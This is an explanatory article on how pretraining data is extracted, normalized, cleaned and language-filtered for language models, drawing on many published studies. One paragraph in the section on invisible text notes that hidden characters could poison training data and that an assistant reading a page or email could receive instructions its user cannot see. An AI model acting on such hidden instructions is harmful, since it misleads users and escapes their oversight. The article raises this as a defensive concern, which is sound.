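# How Preprocessing of Pretraining Data Shapes Language Model Behavior

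## How web text becomes training data

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers show it an enormous number of documents, mostly from the web, have it repeatedly guess the next piece of text, and adjust its internal numbers after every guess. This phase, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge of language and of the world. Developers then use shorter rounds of post-training to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Before pretraining, they run raw crawled pages through a preprocessing pipeline, an ordered series of steps that produces the text on which the model trains.

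The raw material comes from web crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and store what each server sends back. Many developers start from the archives of Common Crawl, a nonprofit organization that publishes a new snapshot of the web roughly every month; the one for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the August snapshot covers 2.14 billion pages, of which only 0.7 billion are at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. A pipeline that pools dozens of snapshots therefore collects many pages repeatedly. The same announcement lists the raw files at about 85 tebibytes after compression and the plain-text versions at under 6, which suggests how little of a web page is prose.

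A language model works with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens and converts each one to a single number. A token is often a word or part of one. For example, a tokenizer might cut "preprocessing" into "pre", "process" and "ing". Developers build the tokenizer's fixed vocabulary from sample text before they train the model, usually with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring units. The model then represents each token as an embedding, a list of learned numbers.

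*From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026) describes ELMOD, a German-first model built at Fraunhofer IIS to run on phones. The team capped its vocabulary at about 65,000 tokens so that each token number fits into two bytes. Each token's embedding has 2,560 numbers, so the embedding table holds about 166 million of the model's 2.7 billion parameters. Preprocessing a page affects the model only by changing the sequence of token numbers it trains on. Stripping an accent or flattening a table alters that sequence, and dropping the page removes it.

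### The steps and their order

A standard pipeline first extracts the main text from a web page's code, leaving out menus, advertisements and scripts. Unicode normalization then gives equivalent text the same encoding. For example, "é" can be stored as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and a computer treats the two as different until they are normalized. The NFC form joins accents to letters, and NFKC also replaces variants such as ² with plain characters such as 2. Language identification then labels each document with its language, usually with a confidence score, and developers discard documents that score below a cutoff.

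Quality filters remove text that a rule or trained classifier marks as poor training material, while harmful-content filters remove text that is dangerous, toxic or otherwise unwanted, often using a blocklist of web addresses. Deduplication removes repeated or nearly repeated text. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near copies, most developers use MinHash, which compares short fingerprints of the documents' word sequences. Tokenization is the last step.

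Few real pipelines run in exactly this order. The pipeline in *K2-V2* (2025), from the K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, comes close: extraction, language identification, address blocklist, line cleaning, document filtering, removal of personal information, deduplication. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) applied the blocklist before extraction and deduplicated before filtering when they built *FineWeb2*, a corpus covering more than a thousand languages. Developers usually leave deduplication until the end because it takes so much computation, but doing it earlier meant that each of the team's filtering experiments showed directly how the finished dataset would perform. Gold and colleagues do part of their normalization at the very end, inside the tokenizer, which applies NFKC and strips accents. In *ReScraper* (2026), a single small language model extracts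 the main text of a page and then decides how to clean it.

The order of preprocessing steps can determine which text a model is trained on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a pipeline that started with 245 billion pages. Reflection removed exact duplicates first, then sorted the remaining 97 billion documents by subject before applying any quality rules. As a check, the company ran a widely used set of quality rules on the math, code and science text it had kept in the end. The rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each subject. Other developers commonly apply such rules near the start, to all the text at once.

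The share of documents a step removes also depends on where it comes in the pipeline. *CuraWeb* (2026) applies exact deduplication directly after the language filter and goes from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, a loss of 78%. The K2 team applied it to documents that had already passed the quality filters and went from 48.8 billion to 40.2 billion, a loss of 18%. The corpora also differ, so order explains only part of the gap. For both reasons, a removal rate from one pipeline is a poor guide to the same step in another.

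### How much text disappears

Gold and colleagues counted how many documents from one Common Crawl snapshot remained after each preprocessing step. They put steps that took little compute early so that later steps would have less to process.

| After this step | Documents left | Share of snapshot | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,301,223,474 | 100% | |
| Language filter | 19,204,588 | 0.83% | 0.83% |
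| Line filter | 15,988,956 | 0.69% | 83.26% |
| Document filter | 3,725,618 | 0.16% | 23.30% |
| Address blocklist | 3,683,040 | 0.16% | 98.86% |
| Profanity filter | 3,649,619 | 0.16% | 99.09% |
| Deduplication | 1,865,670 | 0.08% | 51.12% |

The language filter removes more than 99% of the snapshot. Most of this removal was intended, since the team wanted German text from this source and took its English from a ready-made corpus. But the filter may also have missed a good deal of German. W3Techs' *Usage statistics of German for websites* puts German at 6.0% of the websites whose language is known, about seven times the share that passed the filter. The comparison is rough because W3Techs counts websites rather than pages, so a site with few pages counts as much as one with millions, but the gap is wide enough to suggest a problem. The filter relied on the language label from Resiliparse,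 a text-extraction tool. The pipeline in *CORTEX* (2026) uses the same tool only for a quick first pass, then rechecks the surviving pages with a second classifier. This second check catches pages that were wrongly kept but cannot recover those that were wrongly dropped.

About one in ten of the 19 million documents that passed as German survived the remaining steps. The document filter, which sets limits on properties such as length, average word length and the share of common function words, accounts for roughly 70% of the losses after the language step. The blocklist and the profanity filter, the two steps aimed at unwanted content, account for less than half a percent. Removing a small number of documents can still have a large effect, because a few thousand may be most of what the web has on a narrow subject.

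Losses this large are common. Reflection's English-language web text, including math, code and science, shrank from 111 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion between sorting by subject and the last classifier. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, began with 5.4 billion archive records and had 731 million documents left before quality classification and a final round of deduplication.

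### Benchmark scores and behavior

Developers test their pipelines mostly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions scored numerically. Penedo and colleagues averaged results from 84 benchmark tasks in nine languages into one score per language. Gold and colleagues trained versions of their model on 20 billion tokens each and compared their average scores on German tests. The version trained on text that the document filter had rejected did worst, and the one trained on text that had passed the basic filters did clearly better. Reflection accepts a change if it reliably lowers the model's error in predicting held-out text and doesn't worsen results on downstream evaluations.

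These are sensible tests of whether a model became more capable. They would not detect that a model had become more likely to recite a stranger's phone number, or worse at handling a regional dialect. An average score can also jump for reasons that have little to do with the general quality of the text. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two runs that branched from the same partly trained model and differed only in that one included instruction data (worked examples of requests and answers) as 7% of the text in its final phase. That run scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, a margin large enough to reorder public rankings. The score alone does not show how much of the gain came from new knowledge and how much from practice with the question format.

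Outsiders often cannot check which preprocessing choices change what a model does, as distinct from its average score, because many developers disclose little about pretraining. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining and found that the average release met 8.9. Of the 27 releases whose developers had published the model but little of what went into it, ten described their data-processing methods well enough to earn credit.

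The evidence so far suggests that post-training does not fully erase the effects of preprocessing. In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining data of small models at Meta and concluded that post-training sharpens abilities a model already has but does not reliably supply missing ones. They measured reasoning and the use of software tools, so the conclusion may not extend to other behavior. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports a more direct test on OLMo 2, an open model. The researchers gave identical post-training to a model that had seen certain documents and to a control that had not, and about nine tenths of the raw difference between the two remained. The documents did become harder to detect. For pages from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, detection accuracy fell from 0.96 to about 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is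 guessing.

### Three kinds of evidence

The OLMo 2 experiment follows the logic of a paired run, in which two training runs differ in only one preprocessing choice. Penedo and colleagues describe the standard method. They trained two models of 1.46 billion parameters (learned numbers) with the same architecture, tokenizer and amount of text, but applied a processing step to the data for only one of them. Any difference between the models that is larger than chance then comes from that step.

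Paired runs are expensive, so they are kept small, and small runs can mislead. Reflection found little signal in models with fewer than half a billion active parameters, and it treats differences below 5% in computing efficiency as noise. The best amount of web text to keep also changed with model size, from the top three of twenty quality tiers for the smallest models to the top six for the largest test models. A full-scale run exhausts the good text and has to repeat it, but a short run does not, so Reflection shrank the data for its small runs to imitate the repetition. Paired runs also provide information only about the outcomes that researchers measure, though these need not be benchmark scores. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) summarizes work in which researchers retrained models on deduplicated text and found that attacks meant to recover private training data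 succeeded less often.

A cheaper source of evidence is a natural comparison between existing models that happen to differ in a preprocessing choice, and usually in other ways too. Natural comparisons can include models so large that few people could afford a paired run, and they cover systems that people actually use. A pattern that recurs across many developers' models deserves attention, but it is hard to attribute a difference between models to any one choice. For example, ELMOD performs about as well in German as multilingual models trained on more than twice as much text. Its filters may be one reason, but so may its tokenizer, its training schedule, its large share of German text and the passages that another model rewrote for it.

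A data trace follows a behavior or a token back to particular training text. If a model recites a paragraph word for word and the corpus contains four thousand copies of it, those copies are almost certainly the source. Tracing requires access to the corpus, and the K2 team gives this as a reason for publishing its own, saying that a model's strengths and weaknesses are hard to trace to their origins without the training text. Finding the source does not show that a different filter setting would have prevented the behavior. Testing that requires training the model again with that setting. Traces work worst for text that a pipeline removed, because the final corpus no longer contains it. An investigator needs a copy from before filtering, which Penedo and colleagues released along with the finished version of their dataset.

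## Extracting text and normalizing its characters

A crawled page arrives as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. An extraction tool estimates which parts are the main text and writes them out as plain characters, replacing the layout with spaces and line breaks. If the tool drops a table or removes the line breaks and indentation from program code, later steps cannot restore what was lost because they work only on the extracted text.

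### Extraction tools

Many large open datasets contain text extracted with one of three free tools. The tool jusText splits a page into blocks and keeps those that look like running prose, based on their length, share of links and number of common function words. Trafilatura also uses rules, but it is designed to keep lists, tables and comments as well. Resiliparse applies simpler rules to the page's tags, and developers choose it mainly for its speed.

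In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) extracted the same Common Crawl pages with Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText. They ran all three versions through the same filtering and deduplication pipeline and trained models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on each. Scores on a standard set of language benchmarks hardly differed. The larger models scored 42.6 with Resiliparse, 41.9 with Trafilatura and 41.2 with jusText, but Resiliparse came last among the smaller models. Averaged over three small runs each, Resiliparse scored 28.3 and Trafilatura 28.6, and scores varied by about a point between runs.

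The surviving pages differed far more than those scores did. Of all the pages that survived the pipeline with at least one tool, 61% survived with only one. A quality filter scores the extracted text, so a page can pass when one tool has extracted it and fail when another has. The choice of tool also affects how well different websites are represented. On 27% of the domains with at least 50 surviving pages, a single tool supplied 60% or more of those pages. Pooling the pages from all three tools increased the amount of usable text by up to 71%, or 58% after another round of deduplication, with benchmark scores about the same. Li and colleagues warn that better coverage may also bring in personal information and toxic text that a single tool would have missed, though they did not measure this.

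The models differed more when the team tested them on tables and code. For tables, the team trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mix in which one fifth of the text came from pages with data tables, then asked them questions about tables from Wikipedia. For code, they added web pages with code samples, either in the last phase of training or from the start, and tested whether the model could complete short programs.

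| Tool used on the added pages | Table questions | Programs, pages added late | Programs, pages added from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 11.9% | 25.0% | 18.1% |
| Trafilatura | 3.7% | 24.0% | 18.6% |
| jusText | 1.6% | 21.4% | 16.1% |
| No added pages | 1.1% | 22.5% | 18.9% |

The table results match how each tool handles tables. jusText generally deletes them. Trafilatura rewrites them in markdown, a simple system of text markers, but sometimes loses the contents of cells. Resiliparse separates the cells with spaces and occasionally runs two columns together. Resiliparse's lead held in every format the team used for the test tables, including markdown, so the model had learned more than one layout. The eight-point gap is hard to attribute to chance, although Li and colleagues could not repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs to measure chance variation. They also could not separate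 the effect of formatting from that of lost cells or surrounding text.

The code results are weaker evidence because Resiliparse and Trafilatura swap ranks between the two setups. The only consistent result is the low score of jusText, which often discards code blocks. Trafilatura strips the indentation from code, which could have hurt its score more than it did. The gap may be small because a quarter of every training mix was ordinary source code with its formatting intact, which may have been enough to teach the model how programs should look.

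Developers can repair some of this damage late in training if they still have the original pages. The 7-billion-parameter model DCLM-7B scored 5.0% on the table questions, while Llama 3 8B scored 29.3%, although the two performed similarly on general language benchmarks. Li and colleagues redid the last phase of DCLM-7B's training with table pages extracted by Resiliparse, then blended the new parameters with the old ones to protect general ability. This raised its score on the table questions to 22.4%.

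Extraction can still affect scores on general benchmarks, even though the three tools nearly tied on them. *Dripper* (2025) presents a tool that uses a small language model to pick out the main content. Its developers cleaned the output of Dripper and Trafilatura in the same way and trained a separate 1-billion-parameter model on about 63 billion tokens of each. The model trained on Dripper's text did better on tests of general knowledge and reading comprehension.

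Scanned books and old PDFs bring other errors, because the file may hold only images, or characters in an outdated font encoding. *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, G and Kezendirane, 2026) describes a model trained mainly on Tamil. One 225-page book for learners of spoken Tamil yielded 320,902 characters, none of them in Tamil script. To find damaged text, the team scored each document by its share of unknown words, fragments and impossible spellings, and then read a sample. Three of the ten scanned documents that had passed were two-column pages whose lines the software had interleaved, so the words were real but the sentences made no sense. The score also flagged 29% of a collection of classical Tamil texts that read fine, because it was built on modern web text and their vocabulary was old.

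### Code points and bytes

Computers store extracted text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, gives each character a number called its code point. The code point of "é" is 233, usually written in hexadecimal as U+00E9. UTF-8 is the most common way of storing code points as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Van der Goot (2026) reports in *From Bytes to Subwords* that 98.3% of websites use UTF-8, as do all the text models he knows of on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

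UTF-8 uses one to four bytes per character. Unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation take one byte each. For example, "e" is 65 in hexadecimal. For a two-byte character, UTF-8 splits the code point's binary digits into a group of five and a group of six. It adds 110 before the first group, which signals that one more byte follows, and 10 before the second. For "é", the eleven digits are 00011 101001. Adding the markers gives 11000011 10101001, which is C3 A9 in hexadecimal.

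The two-part version of the letter, a plain "e" followed by the combining accent U+0301, takes three bytes (65 CC 81) instead of two. Many tokenizers start from bytes, so they can turn the two versions into different tokens. A blocklist or a duplicate search can also miss a match because the bytes differ. After Kumaresan and colleagues found a conversation in their pretraining text that an exclusion check should have caught, their changes included normalizing the text before comparing it.

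The number of bytes also depends on the script. In Van der Goot's examples of the word for "children", Danish "børn" has four letters and five bytes, Ukrainian "діти" has four letters and eight bytes, and Chinese "孩子们" has three characters and nine bytes. A tokenizer that works from bytes therefore starts with longer sequences for most non-Latin scripts and has to learn more merges to shorten them.

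### The four normalization forms

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four forms of normalization, all of which begin by splitting characters into their parts and sorting any combining marks into a fixed order. NFD stops there, while NFC then rejoins the parts where the standard allows. NFKD and NFKC follow the same steps as NFD and NFC, respectively, but their splitting step also replaces stylistic variants with plain characters. For example, the ligature "ﬁ" becomes "f" and "i", and a circled number becomes the bare number.

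| Text | Original bytes | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| é as one code point | C3 A9 | C3 A9 | 65 CC 81 | C3 A9 | 65 CC 81 |
| é as letter plus accent | 65 CC 81 | C3 A9 | 65 CC 81 | C3 A9 | 65 CC 81 |
| x² | 78 C2 B2 | 78 C2 B2 | 78 C2 B2 | 78 32 | 78 32 |
| Devanagari क़ as one code point | E0 A5 98 | E0 A4 95 E0 A4 BC | E0 A4 95 E0 A4 BC | E0 A4 95 E0 A4 BC | E0 A4 95 E0 A4 BC |
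| Cyrillic а | D0 B0 | D0 B0 | D0 B0 | D0 B0 | D0 B0 |

The third row shows the main risk of NFKC, which changes "x²" into "x2" and "1¼" into "11⁄4". *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its model Gopher, acknowledges that the tokenizer's use of NFKC turned exponents into ordinary digits, in the test questions as well as the training text. DeepMind said it would use lossless forms in future. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". Its guidance page, *Normalization*, recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers such as usernames, where lookalike variants are a security concern.

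The fourth row shows an exception to the rule that NFC joins marks to letters. For a set of letters, mostly from Indian scripts and Hebrew, the standard keeps the parts separate in every normalization form. Normalization still makes the text consistent, which is what matching requires, but a developer who assumes that NFC always produces the single-character version will search for the wrong bytes.

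No form changes the Cyrillic letter in the last row into the similar-looking Latin "a" (byte 61), because the two belong to different alphabets. For the same reason, the forms do not merge the Persian "ی" with the Arabic "ي", although keyboards and websites often use one in place of the other. Unicode does not split the Polish "ł" or the Danish "ø" into a letter and an accent, so normalization never turns them into "l" and "o". All four forms also leave invisible characters such as the zero-width joiner unchanged.

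### How much normalization matters

Van der Goot examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in November 2025. He passed test characters through each tokenizer and compared the output with the four Unicode normalization forms. He found NFC in 242 models and the other forms in 9. His methods detected no standard form in the remaining models, about half of the total. These counts are weak evidence of how many developers weighed the options, since the 500 models share only 255 distinct tokenizers.

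He argues that normalization discards information, because different keyboards and input methods produce different encodings of the same character. To test this, he trained a simple statistical classifier to recognize 2,307 languages from short character sequences. It labeled 91.75% of texts correctly without normalization and 91.70% with NFC. Accuracy was higher without normalization in all ten repetitions, each with a different split of the data, so the difference is probably real, though it amounts to only one text in two thousand.

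Gorman and Pinter (2024), in *Don't Touch My Diacritics*, made the opposite recommendation, based on a different task. They trained a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of sentences, on a Hindi corpus that encoded some words, such as "बाढ़" (flood), in two ways. Applying NFKC to the training and test text raised the share of words the parser attached correctly from 87.09% to 87.38%, an increase of about three words in a thousand.

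The two results are compatible, because an unusual encoding is a clue to where a text came from, which helps a program identify its language, but it also makes words harder for a program to recognize. Both effects are very small, and neither study tested a large generative model. A large model may well learn from its data that two encodings of a word are equivalent, though it sees few examples of rare words. NFC also has a limited effect on a typical web corpus, because text that is not already in NFC is rare, as the Unicode Consortium notes. The strongest reasons for using NFC are practical, since it takes almost no computation and makes comparisons in later steps reliable.

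Removing all accents does more harm. Developers sometimes do it because marked text takes more computation to process. Gorman and Pinter found that the tokenizer of Meta's first Llama model splits a fully marked Arabic verse into 62 tokens, and the same verse without its marks into 28. But the marks can distinguish words, as in Greek, where "νόμος" means law and "νομός" means county. GreekBERT, a language model whose developers stripped all accents from its training text, does poorly at analyzing word forms, and Gorman and Pinter suggest that this may be why.

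Inconsistent marks can also change a model's output. Gorman and Pinter tested a Russian-to-Hebrew translation system on words with and without the optional stress mark. It translated "падают" (they fall) correctly without the mark but as "grow" with it. It translated a related verb correctly only with the mark. These are two individual examples from a specialized translation model.

Whether a pipeline strips accents can depend on which Unicode normalization form it applies first. According to Hugging Face's *Normalizers*, the documentation for a widely used tokenizer library, developers should run the accent-stripping option after NFD or NFKD, which separate accents from their letters. NFC and NFKC instead combine most accented letters into single characters, which the option leaves unchanged. The German word "für" therefore becomes "fur" if the option runs after NFD but stays "für" if it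 runs after NFC. Readers can't tell which happened if a report mentions only "accent stripping".

### Whitespace and control characters

Many cleaning scripts reduce a run of spaces to a single space, which rarely changes the meaning of ordinary prose. In Python, however, the number of spaces at the start of a line determines which loop or function the line belongs to, so the same rule breaks the program. Kumaresan and colleagues made this mistake in the first build of their English, math and code data, where a script collapsed every run of four or more spaces. In a sample of 500 Python files, 106 still had valid syntax. After they rebuilt the data with whitespace intact, the number rose to 452, and most of the remaining failures were files written in an older version of Python.

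The build's automatic checks missed the error, but an AI coding agent found it by reading the finished documents. The case is strong evidence of damage to the data, but the team fixed the error before pretraining, so its effect on a model is unknown. Li and colleagues' small differences on code suggest that some badly formatted examples do little harm if a model also trains on enough intact ones. Here the error affected the main supply of code, so few intact examples would have remained.

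The same team had trained an earlier model with a worse version of the problem. Its tokenizer replaced every stretch of whitespace, including line breaks, with one space. When the team encoded and decoded 320 multi-line code samples and 204 passages of verse, none came back intact. The model had never received a line break, so it could not represent a list, a poem or an indented program. The replacement tokenizer reproduced every test text exactly. Kumaresan and colleagues do not credit any particular improvement to this fix because they changed many other things in the new model, but the earlier limitation follows directly from how the tokenizer worked.

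Control characters are codes that once gave instructions to printers and terminals. Most are now useless in text, but the tab, the line feed and the carriage return still control layout. Windows files mark the end of a line with a carriage return followed by a line feed. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched many models, mainly by examining their embeddings, for tokens that training had barely affected. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the tokens for the tab, the carriage return and every other basic control character except the line feed appear untrained. Land and Bartolo infer that the text may have been normalized differently in training and in later use. A user who pastes a tab-separated table into GPT-2 would then give it a token whose embedding carries almost no learned information.

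Land and Bartolo found odd tokens such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly" in Yi 9B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI. Programmers write a line break as a backslash followed by the letter n. If a script drops the backslash, the n is left attached to the first word of the next line. Land and Bartolo think such an error in the text used to build the vocabulary may have produced the tokens, though they could not inspect that text. The direct harm is probably small, since each token wastes one place in a vocabulary of 64,000. The tokens matter more because they suggest that the vocabulary and the model came from differently processed text.

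Land and Bartolo's main advice is to process text the same way when building the tokenizer, training the model and running it for users, with particular attention to carriage returns. Replacing tabs with spaces, for example, does little damage if it happens at every stage, but if it happens only in training, users can still type a tab, which the model has never learned.

### Text that people cannot see

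Some Unicode characters have no visible shape. The zero-width joiner and non-joiner indicate whether neighboring letters should connect. Tag characters are an invisible copy of the basic Latin alphabet. They are now used mainly in certain flag emoji, where they follow a plain black flag and spell out a region's code.

Land and Bartolo, who both worked at Cohere, found that the vocabulary of the company's Command R model contained tokens made of parts of the English flag emoji, including its invisible tag characters. They traced these tokens to an open-source program for parsing Wikipedia, which was mistakenly converting pictures of flags into emoji. The program's maintainers released a correction that Land and Bartolo submitted, but other models may have used text from the older version. This diagnosis is firmer than the ones for GPT-2 and Yi because Land and Bartolo found the step that produced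 the characters. They did not report that the tokens made Command R behave dangerously.

Invisible text matters for safety because a model can receive text that people don't see. Someone who wanted to influence a model could hide material in a training sample without a reviewer noticing, and a zero-width character in the middle of a word can prevent a simple filter from recognizing it. A similar risk exists when people use a finished model. An assistant that reads a web page or an email may receive instructions that are invisible to its user, who then can't tell why it acted as it did. Pages can also hide ordinary text through their HTML, for example by making it the same color as the background, so the risk also depends on whether the extraction tool keeps that text.

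Deleting every invisible character would solve part of the problem but introduce misspellings in several languages. According to Gorman and Pinter, Malayalam and Telugu use the non-joiner, and Marathi and Sinhala the joiner, to control how consonants combine. Both characters are missing from the vocabulary of mT5, a multilingual model from Google, presumably because a cleaning step removed them from its training text. In *Evaluating In-Context Learning and Retrieval Strategies for Devanagari Post-OCR Correction* (2026), some models made the opposite error, inserting joiners where they did not belong, so researchers had to delete joiners from the models' answers before scoring them.

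A safer rule depends on context. It keeps joiners next to letters of scripts that need them, keeps tag characters only inside valid flag emoji, and removes or reports all other invisible characters. Reviewers also need a display that shows any that remain.

### Choices by kind of text

For code, the important choices are an extraction tool that preserves line breaks and indentation, and cleaning rules that leave whitespace unchanged. The normalization form matters less, because no form changes the 128 basic characters in which most code is written. NFKC can still alter text inside quotation marks, so NFC is safer. One quick check, used by Kumaresan and colleagues, is to run a few hundred files sampled from the finished data through a parser for the language and compare the failure rate with that of the original files. A second is to encode and decode the same files with the tokenizer and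 compare the output with the input.

Mathematical text needs NFC, because NFKC erases exponents and the special letter styles that distinguish one symbol from another. Formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language that writes x² as "x^2", are safe under every normalization form, but the extraction tool has to keep them. Later filters can also remove mathematical text by mistake. Kumaresan and colleagues introduced a filter for very long lines, checked the 13,521 documents it had removed, and found that most were legitimate math pages written as one line. A good test is to put expressions such as x², ¼ and ℍ, along with a LaTeX formula and a small table, in a sample web page and compare the pipeline's output with the original.

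Indic scripts benefit from NFC because both encodings of a letter are common in real text. They also need a rule for joiners that fits each language. Kumaresan and colleagues delete joiners after the Tamil sign that removes a consonant's vowel, but their tokenizer accepts joiners elsewhere. To check the normalization, a developer can confirm that both encodings of a word such as "बाढ़" produce the same tokens. The developer can also count the joiners in each language before and after cleaning. If the count drops to zero in Marathi or Malayalam, a general rule has probably removed part of the spelling.

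Arabic script also needs NFC, which puts the marks above and below letters into a consistent order. Gorman and Pinter found the same Arabic word with its marks in different orders in two professional corpora. Some files store a separate character for each shape that a letter takes within a word. NFKC has the advantage of converting these to the standard letter, but it also expands "ﷺ", a single character for a blessing, into a phrase of 18 characters, so a replacement table limited to letter shapes is more precise. Persian needs additional rules for its own letters and for the non-joiner, which it uses inside words. In *Persian-Phi*, Akhlaghi, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2025) normalized their Persian text before learning the new vocabulary from it, which prevents variant spellings from taking up separate tokens. Users' input must then be normalized in the same way, and a developer can check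 this by typing a word once with the Persian "y" and once with the Arabic "y" and comparing the tokens that reach the model.

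## Sorting text by language

Most web pages have no label for their language, so a pipeline has to infer it from the extracted text. The developer of an English model keeps only the pages a classifier labels English. The developer of a multilingual model also uses the labels to choose the filtering rules for each page and to decide how much of each language to include. A wrong label can therefore cause the pipeline to remove a page or to filter it by another language's rules.

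### How a language classifier works

Most pipelines use a small classifier based on character n-grams, which are short runs of neighboring characters. The three-character n-grams in "the cat" include "the", "he " and "cat". The classifier learns from labeled text how strongly each n-gram indicates each language. For example, "sch" is common in German and "ção" in Portuguese. It then combines the evidence from all of a new page's n-grams into a score for each language in its training data, and the scores add up to one. The language with the highest score becomes the label, and the developer compares that score with the cutoff. Van der Goot's experiment showed that Unicode normalization barely changes the result.

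The free classifiers differ mainly in how many languages they recognize and what text they were trained on. A widely used version of fastText recognizes 176 languages. According to *CocoonBench* (2026), a test of multilingual search agents, it was trained on text from Wikipedia, a collection of example sentences and a news site, and its reported accuracy is about 96.5%. GlotLID recognizes 1,880 languages and has separate labels for the same language in different scripts. Larger neural networks can also identify languages, but Penedo and colleagues considered them too slow and expensive for a whole web crawl.

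### Choosing a cutoff

Zhao and colleagues kept pages for their English models if fastText scored them at least 0.65 for English. At the same cutoff, about 40% of the documents in nearly 100 Common Crawl snapshots count as English. Akhlaghi and colleagues required 0.8 for Persian. Two older multilingual corpora each used a single cutoff for all their languages, 0.7 in mC4 and 0.5 in CC-100. A single cutoff affects languages unequally because a page's score depends partly on which other languages the classifier can identify. The classifier may assign part of the score for good Slovak text to Czech, whereas Thai has its own script and there are few languages to confuse it with.

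For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues set a cutoff for each language from the scores of the pages that GlotLID had assigned to it. They took the median score and subtracted one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. They raised any result below 0.3 to 0.3 and lowered any result above 0.9 to 0.9. A language with a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.12 would get a cutoff of 0.83.

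They based this rule on paired runs in nine languages. For each language, they trained models on about 30 billion tokens filtered at different cutoffs and compared the average benchmark scores. The table shows six of the languages. Where two cutoffs tied for the best score, it gives the lower one.

| Language | Score with no cutoff | Best score | Cutoff with best score | Text removed at that cutoff | Cutoff from the rule |
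|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 14.9% | 16.1% | 0.900 | 5.4% | 0.881 |
| Chinese | 14.4% | 15.1% | 0.895 | 25.0% | 0.742 |
| Hindi | 9.7% | 9.8% | 0.483 | 5.0% | 0.683 |
| Russian | 12.0% | 12.7% | 0.918 | 5.0% | 0.900 |
| Swahili | 8.8% | 11.6% | 0.544 | 70.0% | 0.300 |
| Turkish | 10.9% | 11.5% | 0.866 | 10.0% | 0.875 |

The clearest gain was in Swahili, where removing 70% of the text labeled as Swahili raised the score by almost three points, probably because much of it was noise or in other languages. Most of the other gains are small enough to be chance. Raising the Turkish cutoff from 0.704 to 0.724 removed only about 1% more of the text, yet the score dropped from 10.3% to 9.3%. Such a small change in the data is unlikely to do that much harm, so a difference of about one point means little. The team reports that its rule picked a value in the best-scoring range for seven of the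 nine languages, all but Chinese and Hindi. Because the scores are so noisy, this result only modestly supports the exact formula.

Without any cutoff, models trained on text labeled by GlotLID did better than models trained on text labeled by fastText in the languages with more data, and slightly worse in the languages with less. The team chose GlotLID because it covers far more languages.

A cutoff also works as a rough quality filter, since noisy text tends to get lower scores, but it does not catch spam written in fluent sentences. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, had an AI agent search the Slovak part of FineWeb2 for systematic defects. It found a machine-generated content farm that supplied 1.4 million documents, or 5.3% of the total. These documents had an average language score of 0.98, far above the Slovak cutoff of 0.667.

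### Why rare languages fill up with other text

Even a very accurate classifier can produce a corpus for a rare language that is almost entirely in other languages. Suppose a crawl has a billion pages, of which 10,000 are in the rare language. A classifier with 99% recall finds 9,900 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also mislabels about a million pages in other languages as the rare one. Only about 1% of the resulting corpus is in the intended language.

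The share of correctly labeled pages is called precision. If *x* is the language's share of the crawl, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

precision = *x r* / (*x r* + (1 − *x*) *f*)

For the rare language, *x* is 0.00001 and the precision is 0.98%. On a test set where half the pages are in the language, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.9%. For English, which makes up about 40% of the web, the precision would be over 99.8%. For even half of the rare-language corpus to be in that language, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

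Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) derived this formula in *Language ID in the Wild* while trying to build a corpus of a thousand languages at Google. Their example assumes 100 billion pages and a false-positive rate ten times lower, yet less than 0.1% of the resulting corpus is in the right language. They recommend that developers report each language's false-positive rate on English and other major languages, since most of the wrong pages will come from those languages.

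A higher cutoff helps only if mislabeled pages score lower than correctly labeled ones, and often they don't. Half of the text that the Google team's classifier labeled Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, consisted of English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times. The n-grams "essa", "ess" and "sa" are among the most common in Oromo, so each repetition raised the classifier's confidence score.

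### What speakers found in the corpora

Caswell and colleagues ran a classifier for 224 languages over about 100 billion documents. The classifier had done very well on held-out test text, but when people read samples of the resulting corpora, they found that for many of the less common languages, only around 5% of the text was in the right language. The "Chechen" corpus was mostly Russian with a space between every two letters, and the "Aymara" corpus was mostly text garbled by old fonts. The team raised median precision from 5.5% to 71.2% by filtering with word lists and training a stronger classifier.

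*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) showed that published corpora had the same problem. Volunteers read about 100 lines from each of 205 single-language or translation corpora. Fifteen of the samples contained no correct sentences. In mC4, which Google used to train its mT5 model, 16% of the lines were in the wrong language when every language counted equally, but only 2.3% when larger languages counted for more. For OSCAR, another web corpus, the figures were 6.3% and 0.5%. A corpus can therefore have a low overall error rate even when the text in some of its smaller languages is unusable.

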